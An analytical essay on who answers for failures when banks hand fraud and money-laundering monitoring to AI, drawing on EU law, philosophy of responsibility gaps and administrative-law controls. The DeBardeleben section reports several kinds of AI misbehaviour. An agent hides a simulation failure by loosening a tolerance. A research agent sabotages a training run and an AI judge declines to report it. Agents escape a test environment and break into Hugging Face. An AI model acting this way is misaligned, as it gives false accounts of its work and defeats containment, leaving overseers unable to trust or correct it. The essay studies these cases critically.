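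The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for when the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision or a law authorises it. In the SCHUFA case, the court held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse credit. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

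The ruling partly supports the regulators' view, because it prevents a situation in which neither company is accountable. But it complicates that view by making the vendor answerable for a decision as well as the firm that used the score. The vendor's legal position also comes to depend on its customer's behaviour, since SCHUFA is deciding if loan officers almost always follow its score but only supplying information if they regularly depart from it. The court ruled only on credit scoring. Its reasoning would seem to extend to a vendor's fraud score if banks closed people's accounts more or less automatically because of it, though a court might first consider how badly the closure affected the person.

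### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead attaches duties to particular uses of AI and places most of those duties on the company that develops the system. It bans a few uses, sets separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and reserves its heaviest duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Most other systems fall largely outside the Act.

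In finance, the high-risk list includes software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, and software that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The creditworthiness entry expressly excludes software for detecting financial fraud.

Banks' money laundering monitoring is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though vendors of compliance software sometimes tell banks that it is high-risk. According to the Act's preamble, even the state's financial intelligence units, which receive banks' reports of suspicious payments, should not count as high-risk users of AI when they analyse information under anti-money-laundering law. The classification could change if a bank used the same software for another purpose, such as feeding its laundering scores into decisions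 on personal loans. For ordinary monitoring, a bank's duties come mainly from financial regulation and data protection law.

Under the 2024 text, the duties on listed high-risk uses were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whichever date applies, a bank using a credit scoring system will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the data it feeds in, monitor the results and keep logs. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think risks have emerged.

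Reed and colleagues point out that only the last of these is an absolute duty. The rest require care, mostly through procedures. They worry that compliance will turn into ticking boxes, since an official can confirm that a test was done without judging whether it was good. The Act makes this easier for banks by letting them meet its monitoring duty through the internal governance rules they already follow.

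### Whether reasonable steps excuse too much

The same worry applies to the British regime. Suppose a manager buys a fraud system from a respected vendor, commissions tests, takes the results to a committee and reads monthly reports on the system. If the system then fails, the manager can produce a file showing that every step was reasonable.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard works through a similar case. An AI tool performs well in testing, but advisers warn the manager that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly because of inherent limits in the technology. The manager puts imperfect safeguards in place and approves it. Customers now wait two days for a decision instead of a month, and 95% get the same result as before, but the other 5% suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable but considers the question open, partly because regulators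 decided most of the relevant enforcement cases before firms used AI like this. At a bank with 200,000 such customers, 10,000 would suffer serious harm, and possibly no individual would face a penalty.

Many of the firm's duties are about outcomes, and Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that these duties are less strict than they appear. In theory, a firm that has treated customers unfairly is in breach whatever its reasons, which would seem to put it in a harder position. But regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm which followed their published guidance need only put the failure right for the future. Regulators mainly ask firms for good governance, which can reduce risk but never remove it, so a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. Reed and colleagues say that together these tendencies reduce an apparently absolute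 duty to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

They also describe an incentive to monitor less, because careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can later use against the firm, while a firm that monitors little can claim it did not know. The Senior Managers Regime partly counters this. A manager must take reasonable steps to stop a breach from continuing, and so can be at fault for failing to look for one. Addleshaw Goddard's manager may have been right to approve the tool in January, but the complaints from the 5% should have arrived by April, and a manager who had set up no way of noticing them would be much harder to excuse.

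A more general reply is that due diligence is also the standard for delegating to people. When an analyst makes a mistake, regulators ask whether the manager hired, trained and supervised the analyst properly, rather than punishing the manager automatically. Reed and colleagues themselves suggest judging AI by whether it performs at least as well as a person, and note that firms already accept the risk of an employee going rogue. It would be strange to hold a manager to a stricter standard for software that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced.

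I think this reply rebuts the charge that due diligence is too weak a standard in principle. A manager whom the FCA questions and then excuses has still been held to account, though not punished.

The comparison with staff still fails in two respects. First, Reed and colleagues argue that agentic AI is less predictable than an employee, because it can mistake correlation for cause and may tolerate risks that the firm would not. The FSB seems to have had a similar concern when it dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". Second, a regulator can interview both an analyst who made a bad judgement and the analyst's manager, and most staff at regulated firms are personally subject to conduct rules. If software made the judgement, only the manager can answer for it, and may know no more about it than the vendor chose to disclose.

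## The view that delegation moves accountability away from people

Critics of delegation argue that, once software defines and detects risk, the manager named as responsible for the software may have known and controlled too little to deserve blame, and may be unable to explain what happened. They can hold this view and still agree with regulators that the bank is legally responsible for its monitoring software and that some manager's statement of responsibilities covers it.

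### A laundering scheme that four people missed

In a hypothetical case, a bank buys software to detect money laundering from a vendor, and its data team trains the software on past cases that investigators reported to the authorities. Over ten months, a gang pays 60 students for the use of their accounts and moves £1.2 million through them, about £2,000 per account per month, to a letting agency it controls. The software scores 58 of the accounts below the alert threshold. The other two raise alerts, and a reviewer closes both. The police find the scheme by chance, and the regulator asks the bank why it noticed nothing.

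Everyone involved has a defence, and every word of it is true.

- The vendor supplied software that worked as its documentation described. The bank provided the training data and chose the threshold.
- The data team used the only labels the bank had, and few of the past cases involved students. In tests the model caught more laundering than the old rules did. The team set the threshold to produce as many alerts as the reviewers could handle.
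- The reviewer had 20 minutes for each alert and saw two students who seemed to be paying rent. Nothing on the screen showed that 58 others were paying the same agency.
- The head of compliance hired outside testers, took their report to the risk committee and read the monthly figures. The figures looked good because they left out any laundering that nobody had found.

### Nobody could have predicted it

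Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that the manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, and someone who then operates it takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. For example, you are to blame if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. No manual can describe what a learning machine will do, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned.

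1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control in detail what a learning system will do.
3. Therefore, when a learning system causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

In the laundering case, the model learned from old cases to treat a student paying £2,000 a month to a letting agency as harmless. Nobody on the data team made that decision. The team could measure the model's error rate on test data, but could not have listed the schemes it would miss.

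The second premise fits a bank less well than it fits some of Matthias's own examples, such as a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor. A bank's model typically stays fixed between updates, so staff can test it, and they could have tried it on invented student accounts before the launch. Matthias's partial answer is that engineers cannot look inside a neural network to see what it has failed to learn, so testing finds only the weaknesses that testers think to look for.

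### Too many contributors

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it (Elish 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*).

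1. How much blame a person deserves depends on how faulty their own contribution was.
2. When many people contribute, each may do something reasonable, or only slightly careless, given what they expect the others to do.
3. Therefore the result can be seriously wrong although no contributor deserves serious blame.

The vendor expected the bank to test the software on its own customers. The data team expected reviewers to notice anything odd, the reviewer expected the software to link related accounts, and the head of compliance expected the testers to find any weakness. Each can honestly point to the person or software they relied on.

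Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that bureaucracies and companies can produce such gaps without AI. AI lengthens the chain of contributors and puts some of them outside the firm. Thompson raised the problem to defend holding individual officials responsible for their own part. Kiener (2025) goes further and describes harm caused by AI as a case of "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible. That may well be the better description of the four people here, but it doesn't help the regulator much, because holding anyone to account can be as hard when four people are each slightly responsible as when nobody is.

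### Blame for the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation.

1. After a failure, people look for human error, and the easiest person to see is whoever was working with the machine.
2. In a highly automated system, that person often has too little information, time or authority to change the result.
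3. Therefore blame tends to fall on someone who had little control, and away from the people who designed the system or decided to use it.

One of her cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, a preliminary report by federal investigators described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic braking, but it did not work while Uber's software was driving. The driver had been looking down and bore some of the blame, but others had disabled a safeguard that would probably have stopped the car.

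Elish also describes how aviation rules can produce this result. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot's fault is recorded. A bank's alert queue can work the same way. The software correctly flagged two accounts, and the reviewer closed both alerts. The reviewer is therefore on record for those two accounts, but nobody is for the 58 that the system missed.

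Elish draws on a few well-known accidents and writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, after inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. Anti-money-laundering failures usually come to light slowly, which may protect the reviewer from blame in the press, but perhaps not from blame by a manager who wants to show the regulator that the bank has disciplined someone.

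### Defending the procedure

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied how auditing spread through British institutions. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors had moved from inspecting an organisation's work to inspecting its systems of control, and that organisations had changed themselves to be easier to audit. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he added that experts who fear blame start managing the risk to their own reputations. He was writing about people and paperwork, but the argument also applies to monitoring software.

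1. Outsiders can seldom check whether a judgement was right, but they can check whether the organisation followed its procedure.
2. People who expect outsiders to question them put their effort into what outsiders can check.
3. Therefore an organisation under scrutiny becomes good at defending its procedure and pays less attention to whether its judgements are right.

The regulator wants to know why the bank thought these 60 accounts were harmless. The head of compliance has a thick file, but it shows only that the bank took care in buying and running the software. That may well be enough to show that a senior manager took reasonable steps, which would excuse them.

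Software makes Power's problem worse in one respect. An analyst who had cleared one of the students would have had a reason, perhaps a poor one, and could have given it to the regulator. Nobody at the bank formed a view on 58 of the accounts, which is partly why the staff defend the procedure rather than a person's judgement.

It is hard to measure how far this happens in practice, and procedures can also improve judgement. For example, if the outside testers had thought to try a network of student accounts, the file would have contained a warning.

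### Consequences that arrive afterwards

In the more recent *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, published in August, DeBardeleben (2026) observes that employers who give a person authority rely partly on that person's good character and partly on the person knowing that they may lose authority later if they misuse it now. An AI system has no career or professional standing to lose. Engineers can correct it after a bad decision, but the prospect of correction did not restrain the system when it acted. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

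DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses as the main example an AI agent that has to recover a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, which would also hide the failure. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but would know that they could face personal consequences. At the bank, an agent with a backlog of alerts could clear it fastest by closing the doubtful ones.

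DeBardeleben argues that being able to predict the consequences of its actions would not necessarily make a system behave better, because it could correctly predict that a shortcut will hide a problem and still take it if its task rewards finishing. Giving AI systems something to lose could backfire, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its mistakes. Corporate liability gives the firm a reason to be careful, but it affects the software only if the firm turns it into limits that apply before the software acts, such as narrow permissions and a rule that whatever proposes an action can't be its only approver.

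Using a second AI model to check the first may not be enough. DeBardeleben cites simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report the sabotage.

The paper does not measure how much the fear of consequences improves human conduct. In compliance work, that fear also has drawbacks, because a reviewer who expects punishment for every missed case has good reason to report almost everyone.

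It also gives only limited support to the claim that delegation moves accountability away from people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. On this account, delegation removes a restraint on conduct, but there are still people who ought to answer for the result.

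### Doubts about the gap

The argument from unpredictability has drawn the most criticism. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame because she was careless, even though she could not have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do. A system's autonomy does not excuse negligence, recklessness or malice. A responsibility gap could therefore arise only where everyone took proper care, and Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to specify when they arise.

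He also doubts that gaps would do much harm. If carelessness is never excused, careless people still face blame, claims for compensation and punishment. This is his reply to the usual worry that people who cannot fairly be blamed will stop being careful.

This is a good reply to Matthias. It lets the regulator ask whether anyone was careless, which is a better question than whether anyone could have foreseen this scheme. The four defences then look incomplete. The data team knew that its training cases included few students and could have told the head of compliance. The head of compliance could have asked what the monthly figures left out.

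However, Königs sets aside the problem of many hands. His engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, whereas a bank divides the work of monitoring among several people. If four people share the work, each can take reasonable care over their own part while nobody checks how the parts fit together. Königs expects some of his findings to apply to such cases, but he does not show how.

His reply also assumes that people know what proper care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this objection to two other philosophers, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI accidents to the collapse of a well-built bridge, which can happen without anyone being to blame. Engineers have set standards of reasonable care for bridges, but it is still disputed whether anyone can do so for AI.

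Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process in which people can blame someone, but can also ask for their reasons or decide what an action shows about the person who did it. Even if nobody deserves blame for the 58 accounts, the regulator can still ask the data team why it trained the model on those cases and expect a proper answer, as long as somebody at the bank can give one.

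Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but disagree about whether they are bad. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks some are welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can reduce the burden on people. This argument seems to fit money laundering poorly, because a missed case mainly harms people outside the bank. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, argues against Königs that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is largely a dispute about words, since Königs could drop the word "gap" and keep his argument.

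### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both sides treat several problems as one. They divide the responsibility gap into four separate gaps, and the table shows how each applies to the laundering case. They apply the third only to public bodies, but a bank that has to answer to its regulator is in a similar position.

| Gap | In the laundering case | What would narrow it |
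|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody is fairly open to blame | Each person took reasonable care over their own part | Give someone both the knowledge and the power to prevent the harm |
| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their actions to each other | The reviewer cannot say why only two accounts raised alerts | Train reviewers in how the model works and what it misses |
| Public accountability: an official cannot explain a decision to a public forum | The head of compliance cannot tell the regulator why the software passed 58 accounts | Keep the ability to explain the system inside the organisation, not only with the vendor |
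| Active responsibility: people do not recognise or act on a duty to prevent harm | The data team sees the threshold as a staffing matter | Make the duty explicit and give people the means and motivation to carry it out |

The division explains why popular remedies solve only part of the problem. Software that explains its scores would help the reviewer, but it would not make the data team see the threshold as its responsibility. A law that made the bank pay regardless of fault could compensate victims, but it might draw attention away from preventing the harm.

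Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control". One of its conditions is that, for each important action a system takes, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its abilities and limits and accepts that others may hold them responsible for the action. The invented bank fails this condition because the data team had most of the understanding, while the head of compliance had the responsibility. The proposal is only a sketch, and the condition may be hard to meet in a large bank, where few people are both senior enough to answer to a regulator and close enough to the model to know its weaknesses.

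### When the bank could have declined

Matthias thought it was unrealistic to do without learning machines. He had in mind tasks such as planetary exploration and diagnosing cancer where no specialist is available. A bank has more choice, because the law requires it to monitor payments but not to use a learned definition of suspicion. It could have kept its written rules, run them alongside the model, or hired more reviewers and lowered the threshold.

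Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on a public road can be culpable for that decision, whatever the car then does. They are less sure about developers, who usually have less say in the decision.

Matthias's argument is therefore much weaker when applied to whoever approved the bank's software. The error rate is what matters in deciding whether to use a machine, but Matthias dismisses such statistics because they cannot guarantee against a particular error. A manager who approves a monitor that misses four laundering schemes in ten knows that it will miss many, though not which ones. The manager may have a good defence, such as that the old rules missed six in ten, but it is still a defence of the manager's own decision, which the regulator can question. Matthias's argument is stronger if the vendor misled the bank about the error rate,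 or if the bank was too small to build its own system and every vendor sold learned models.

The problem of many hands partly remains, because the decision to make the purchase also had many contributors. The risk committee approved it on the advice of the vendor, the testers and the data team. But this is a weak excuse for the bank as a whole, which chose how to divide the work and could have put one person in charge of how the parts fitted together.

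Elish's argument still holds, because the reviewer had no say in whether the bank bought the software but is the person whose name appears on the closed alerts. Power's argument may become stronger, since a bank that must justify its choice to use a system will document that choice more extensively.

DeBardeleben's argument becomes a question of whether the bank took proper care. The bank knew it was handing work from people who worry about their mistakes to software that does not, so a regulator can reasonably ask what the bank did to make up for the loss of that worry.

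## The view that delegation is acceptable within limits set by people

Few members of Congress could say how much of a given chemical is safe in drinking water, so Congress leaves the figure to an agency whose staff can. The agency may then drift from its purpose, for instance by growing too close to the industry it regulates, and the legislators and judges who oversee it understand the subject less well than it does. A manager who hands risk judgements to software has a similar problem, and Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that the solutions may be similar too. He is mainly interested in AI systems that help to govern other AI, but most of his argument applies equally well to a bank's fraud agent.

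### Controls borrowed from administrative law

Caputo takes five controls from American administrative law, which settles what agencies may decide and how.

When Congress delegates a power, it must state an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. For a fraud agent, "stop fraud" would be a poor principle. A better one would specify how many honest customers the bank is willing to inconvenience for each theft it prevents. American courts require very little detail and have accepted "the public interest" as a principle. A learning algorithm can't run without a measurable goal, so Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, expect software to do better than statutes. But a measurable goal can still be the wrong one, as predicting cost was for the hospital software that Obermeyer studied.

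Congress must explicitly give an agency authority to decide questions of major significance, because a general grant of power isn't enough. A bank could likewise let its AI agent propose changes to the amounts in existing rules, but require the risk committee's express permission before it proposes blocking a whole class of payments. Caputo suggests people might reserve some decisions largely for themselves, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI.

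Courts also require an agency to defend a decision with the reasons it had when it acted, not ones its lawyers thought of later. The fraud agent would likewise have to record its reasons when it proposed a rule, though these might not be its true reasons.

Judges often cannot tell whether a limit on a chemical is correct, but they can check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. A risk committee could review the fraud agent's rules in the same way. It might ask whether the analyst who approved the rule against bursts of small transfers had seen which of last month's payments the rule would have blocked. Those payments would probably have included the builder's wages. Caputo claims only that such procedures give a partial guarantee. That seems right, given Power's warning that organisations under scrutiny become good at procedure.

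Finally, agencies publish proposed rules and take comments, partly because the people affected know things the agency doesn't. An employer of casual workers could have told the bank that such employers pay wages in bursts to new payees. But publishing the bank's fraud rules would help thieves avoid them. Coglianese and Lehr point out that American law lets agencies withhold enforcement guidelines if releasing them would help people break the law. The bank could still consult its customers on how long it may hold a payment and how they can get it released.

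The analogy is weakest on what happens when a control finds a fault. A court that rejects a rule sends it back to officials who have to do the work again, and Congress can cut the agency's budget. Software can't bear these consequences, so the controls work only if the organisation using it takes the agency's place and bears them. Caputo describes his analysis as preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't fit many of the problems AI raises. The law he borrows from also changed in 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes because it decided that the practice gave them too much freedom.

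### When AI proposes a threshold

One of Caputo's examples is an AI company that must decide when a new model needs a comprehensive risk evaluation. Setting that threshold requires knowledge of what the model can do and of dangers in fields as different as biology and cybersecurity. Caputo thinks an AI system could reasonably do the research and propose a threshold, as long as people give it clear guidance and it follows a set process. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal.

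Suppose the company has a short test scored out of 100 and a full evaluation that takes six weeks (all numbers here are invented). It has run both on 40 earlier models, and the full evaluation found five of them dangerous. The AI system studies the results and proposes a full evaluation for any model that scores 60 or more on the short test. At that threshold, 12 of the 40 would have qualified, including all five dangerous ones. At 70, only seven would have qualified, including four of the five.

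The accountable person can now make a real decision without following the AI system's analysis in detail. Raising the threshold to 70 would have saved 30 weeks of work but let one dangerous model skip the full evaluation. The person can decide whether saving that time justifies the risk, and can later explain the decision to a regulator or a court. If the AI system had presented only the figure of 60 with a page of supporting argument, the person could have approved or rejected it but would have had little to say about why.

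So the value of the sign-off depends on what the person sees. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) doubt that keeping AI in an advisory role is much of a safeguard. The two economists, from the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, worry that an AI adviser may offer its users a choice between a sensible option and a disastrous one, as human advisers sometimes do. As people come to trust the adviser and forget how to manage without it, they may have no real alternative to accepting its advice. As a precaution, the company could specify which options the AI system must present, such as the results at 50, 60, 70 and 80, and have a second team check a few of the figures.

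Caputo's example is slightly at odds with his suggestion that critical risk thresholds may be too important to delegate freely. The two are consistent if the threshold in the example only triggers more testing, while a critical threshold determines whether a model is too dangerous to release. People could then delegate most of the work on the testing threshold and write the release threshold themselves.

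### Whether software is easier to correct than an official

Supporters of delegation also object that critics tend to compare software with an official who understands the case and can explain it, when real officials make plenty of mistakes. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the well-documented errors and biases of individuals and committees. Caputo adds that algorithms are often, though not always, easier than people to explain and correct.

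Coglianese and Lehr think "black box" is a misleading name for machine learning. Analysts can know what an algorithm is designed to optimize, which inputs it uses and how it combines them mathematically. They usually cannot explain the result in ordinary causal terms, such as by saying that X causes Y and the agency should therefore regulate X.

In a later article, *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) show how much analysts can explain about an algorithm's decision. In their example, an aviation regulator's algorithm refuses to certify a pilot, who suspects that her age was the reason. Analysts can remove age from the data, and if the algorithm then makes 30% more errors when it predicts that candidates are unfit to fly, age matters in general. They can also shuffle the inputs for this one pilot many times. If her result changes only 5% of the time, her age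 probably made little difference in her case. Nobody can do this with a human examiner, who may not know whether the pilot's age influenced the decision and can't judge her afresh a thousand times. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that statisticians had yet to test many of these methods rigorously.

Mistakes can also be easier to correct in a program, since one change alters every later decision, whereas an agency would have to retrain hundreds of staff. But when an authority uses a single system for all its decisions, a mistake in that system affects every similar case, not just some of the cases handled by one careless official. Correctable mistakes are also not always fixed quickly, as Colorado's benefits system showed.

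Coglianese and Lehr think American courts would probably accept an agency's use of machine learning if the agency explained the algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. They cite a 1981 ruling on computer modelling in which the court insisted that ultimate responsibility "remains with the agency rather than the computer". In another case, a court let the Federal Communications Commission use a private company's measurements of radio audiences to apply its limits on station ownership, because the commission still made the final decision. Coglianese and Lehr reason that an algorithm can also be a measuring tool, like the thermometer an official uses to check how a shop stores its fish.

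Comparing a learned risk definition to a thermometer is too generous, because people agree on what a thermometer measures but disagree about what counts as suspicious.

One of their reassurances is also out of date. In 2017 they wrote that algorithms could not create the content of a rule from scratch, so people would have to specify whom a rule covered, what it required and what happened to those who broke it. CommBank's agent now drafts fraud rules, so people keep those choices only if the organisation deliberately reserves them.

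### Routine compliance and financial stability

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six questions for deciding which judgements to reserve for people. They ask whether there are enough data to learn from, whether the rules stay fixed, whether the objective is clear, whether one official could make the decision, whether a person would clearly be responsible for any damage, and how bad a mistake would be. The table shows their answers for four kinds of work, except on the question about responsibility.

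| Task | Data | How far the rules change | Objectives | Who decides | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance and consumer protection | Ample | Very little | Clear | One authority | Small |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Mostly one authority | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, or severe market turmoil | Rare | Completely | Complex | Several authorities | Severe |
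| Global financial crisis | Very rare or none | Completely | Complex and conflicting | Several authorities in several countries | Very severe |

On this view, routine compliance judgements are well suited to delegation, because a supervisor checking thousands of similar reports against a stable rulebook can see how a system performs and correct its mistakes.

Financial stability is poorly suited to delegation, partly because data are scarce. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. Crises also differ in their details, so the authorities learn only afterwards which data they needed, as they did with subprime mortgages in 2008.

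The harder problem is that nobody can fully state the aim in advance. An AI told to "prevent the failure of important banks" would still need instructions on which banks to save, how much public money to spend and who should bear the losses. Ministers, central bankers and others settle these questions during the crisis, using information that some of them have kept confidential until then. They may also change the law, as Switzerland did in 2023 when it used emergency powers to arrange the takeover of the bank Credit Suisse. Such decisions redistribute large sums between citizens, and Danielsson and Uthemann argue that only political leaders have the legitimacy to make them.

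A system that monitors stability still needs a working definition of it, and the obvious proxies, such as how much prices move from day to day, are dangerous. Danielsson and Uthemann argue in a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics that widespread use of AI in trading and risk management will smooth out small movements in calm markets and make extreme ones more likely. If they are right, a monitor that equated stability with calm prices would report that the financial system was getting safer as a crash became more likely.

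Their prediction rests largely on theory. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a game-theoretic model in which institutions that process information quickly and use much the same data all run for safety at the same time. The argument about aims would hold even if AI made crises rarer.

The other end of the table needs more qualification. AI is less suited to detecting money laundering than card fraud, because banks can confirm so few laundering cases. Danielsson and Uthemann give crime and terrorism a separate row, with limited data. A compliance mistake that is small for the financial system can also be very serious for the person concerned, as with the builder's workers. The list of questions therefore seems incomplete without one about how easily that person can get the decision reversed.

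One of Danielsson and Uthemann's own proposals complicates their limit. Because AI could shorten a crisis from days to minutes, they want the authorities to set up automated facilities that might release cash to the markets before a committee could meet. People could choose the trigger and the maximum amount beforehand, and the software would only carry out the plan. But if the aims of a rescue become clear only during the crisis, a trigger chosen in advance will sometimes fire when it shouldn't. Accepting that risk to avoid acting too late may be sensible, but it would mean delegating part of the stability decision.

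Switching the software off may not be a dependable limit either. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, warns that institutions may come to rely on AI so heavily that a shutdown causes more disruption than it prevents. A regulator who relies on this limit would need evidence that banks can operate without the system.

### Whether an optimising system can respond to norms

In *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), Radha Sarma sets much tighter limits on delegation. Sarma distinguishes rules from norms. Software can follow a rule such as "Report every cash deposit above this sum", but no finite list of instructions covers every case of a norm such as "Do not assert anything without sufficient evidence". Sarma argues that systems built by optimisation, including today's large language models, cannot respond to norms, however capable they become.

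On this account, responding to a norm requires treating some boundaries as fixed, whatever the benefit of crossing them. It also requires an alarm that halts the system when it is about to cross one. The alarm can't be just another calculation, because a faulty system might get that wrong too.

Developers typically train language models by having people compare answers, converting those preferences into a single score and adjusting the model towards answers that score highly. Sarma reasons that with a single score, anything can be traded away for enough points. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user can earn 101, the model will sacrifice accuracy to please the user. Sarma also argues that a system that always goes for the highest score never simply stops, and that training it to refuse harmful requests only changes how many points each option earns.

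The conclusion doesn't follow from the way developers train models. The score is used during training, but a finished language model ordinarily produces each word from learned probabilities, without working out what reward the answer would earn. Sarma relies on the same distinction to exempt people, arguing that evolution selected our ancestors for fitness but produced minds that run on their own logic. The paper assumes that the same isn't true of a trained network, though it might be.

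Using a single score also doesn't mean that every boundary can be traded away. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user can never earn more than 10, a system can't raise its score by telling users something false to please them. Sarma would call this a strong preference rather than a real boundary, but a bank may not care about the difference if the system stays within the limit.

In practice these limits often fail. Sarma cites evidence that users can talk models out of their refusals and that models agree with users' false statements. This is a good reason not to rely on a model alone to uphold a norm. It shows that present training is unreliable, but not that no optimising system could ever respond to a norm. That stronger claim is also hard to test, because Sarma holds that outside observation can prove that a system lacks this capacity but never that it has it.

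Even if Sarma is right, much of the case for limited delegation still holds. The paper leaves open whether a system that combines an optimiser with other components could qualify as an agent, and a bank's monitoring arrangement usually does combine them, with fixed limits and an approval step around the model. Sarma compares the missing alarm to a watchdog timer, a circuit that resets a computer when its program hangs, whatever the program was doing. Sarma objects that adding something similar from outside manages the model without making it an agent. But the bank only needs the payment to stop, and that doesn't require the model to be an agent.

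Sarma also concludes that all responsibility rests with designers, deployers and operators, so the responsibility gap is "a mirage". This misses Matthias's point that these people can lack the knowledge and control needed to be held responsible, which remains true even if software can't share the blame.

### A floor under banks' own risk models

Bank regulation already contains an external limit of this kind. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The amount depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets. A loan of 100 million with a risk weight of 50% counts as 50 million, and a safer loan counts for less. Under the standard method, regulators set the weights. With their supervisor's approval, large banks may instead use their own models, which in effect lets them define how risky their loans are.

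The arrangement gives banks a reason to prefer models that produce low figures, and it makes banks hard to compare. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervisors, published a study in which 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were, much as the two versions of Claude did about conference papers. The differences were large enough that an outlying bank whose capital should have been 10% of its risk-weighted assets could have reported 8% or 12%. Some variation is legitimate because some banks make safer loans, and the Committee tries to separate it from variation that comes only from banks' practices. Danielsson and Uthemann recall that the capital figures of institutions that failed in the 2008 crisis had shown no sign of trouble.

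The Committee's answer, agreed in 2017, was the output floor. A bank must use whichever is larger:

risk-weighted assets = max(model figure, 72.5% × standard figure)

If the standard method gives 100 billion and the bank's model gives 55 billion, the bank must use 72.5 billion. At a minimum capital requirement of 8%, it then needs 5.8 billion of capital instead of 4.4 billion. If the model gives 80 billion, the floor has no effect.

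The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. The European Union has applied the wider package, apart from its market risk rules, since January 2025 but chose a longer transition for the floor, according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will start applying them on 1 January 2027, with the full floor due by 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). The United States is further behind. Its regulators issued new capital proposals in March 2026, which Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* describes as a significant recalibration.

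The output floor should bind 24% of banks in 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021, according to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, a Risk.net report on the Committee's figures. The 2028 date is probably too early, given the British and American delays.

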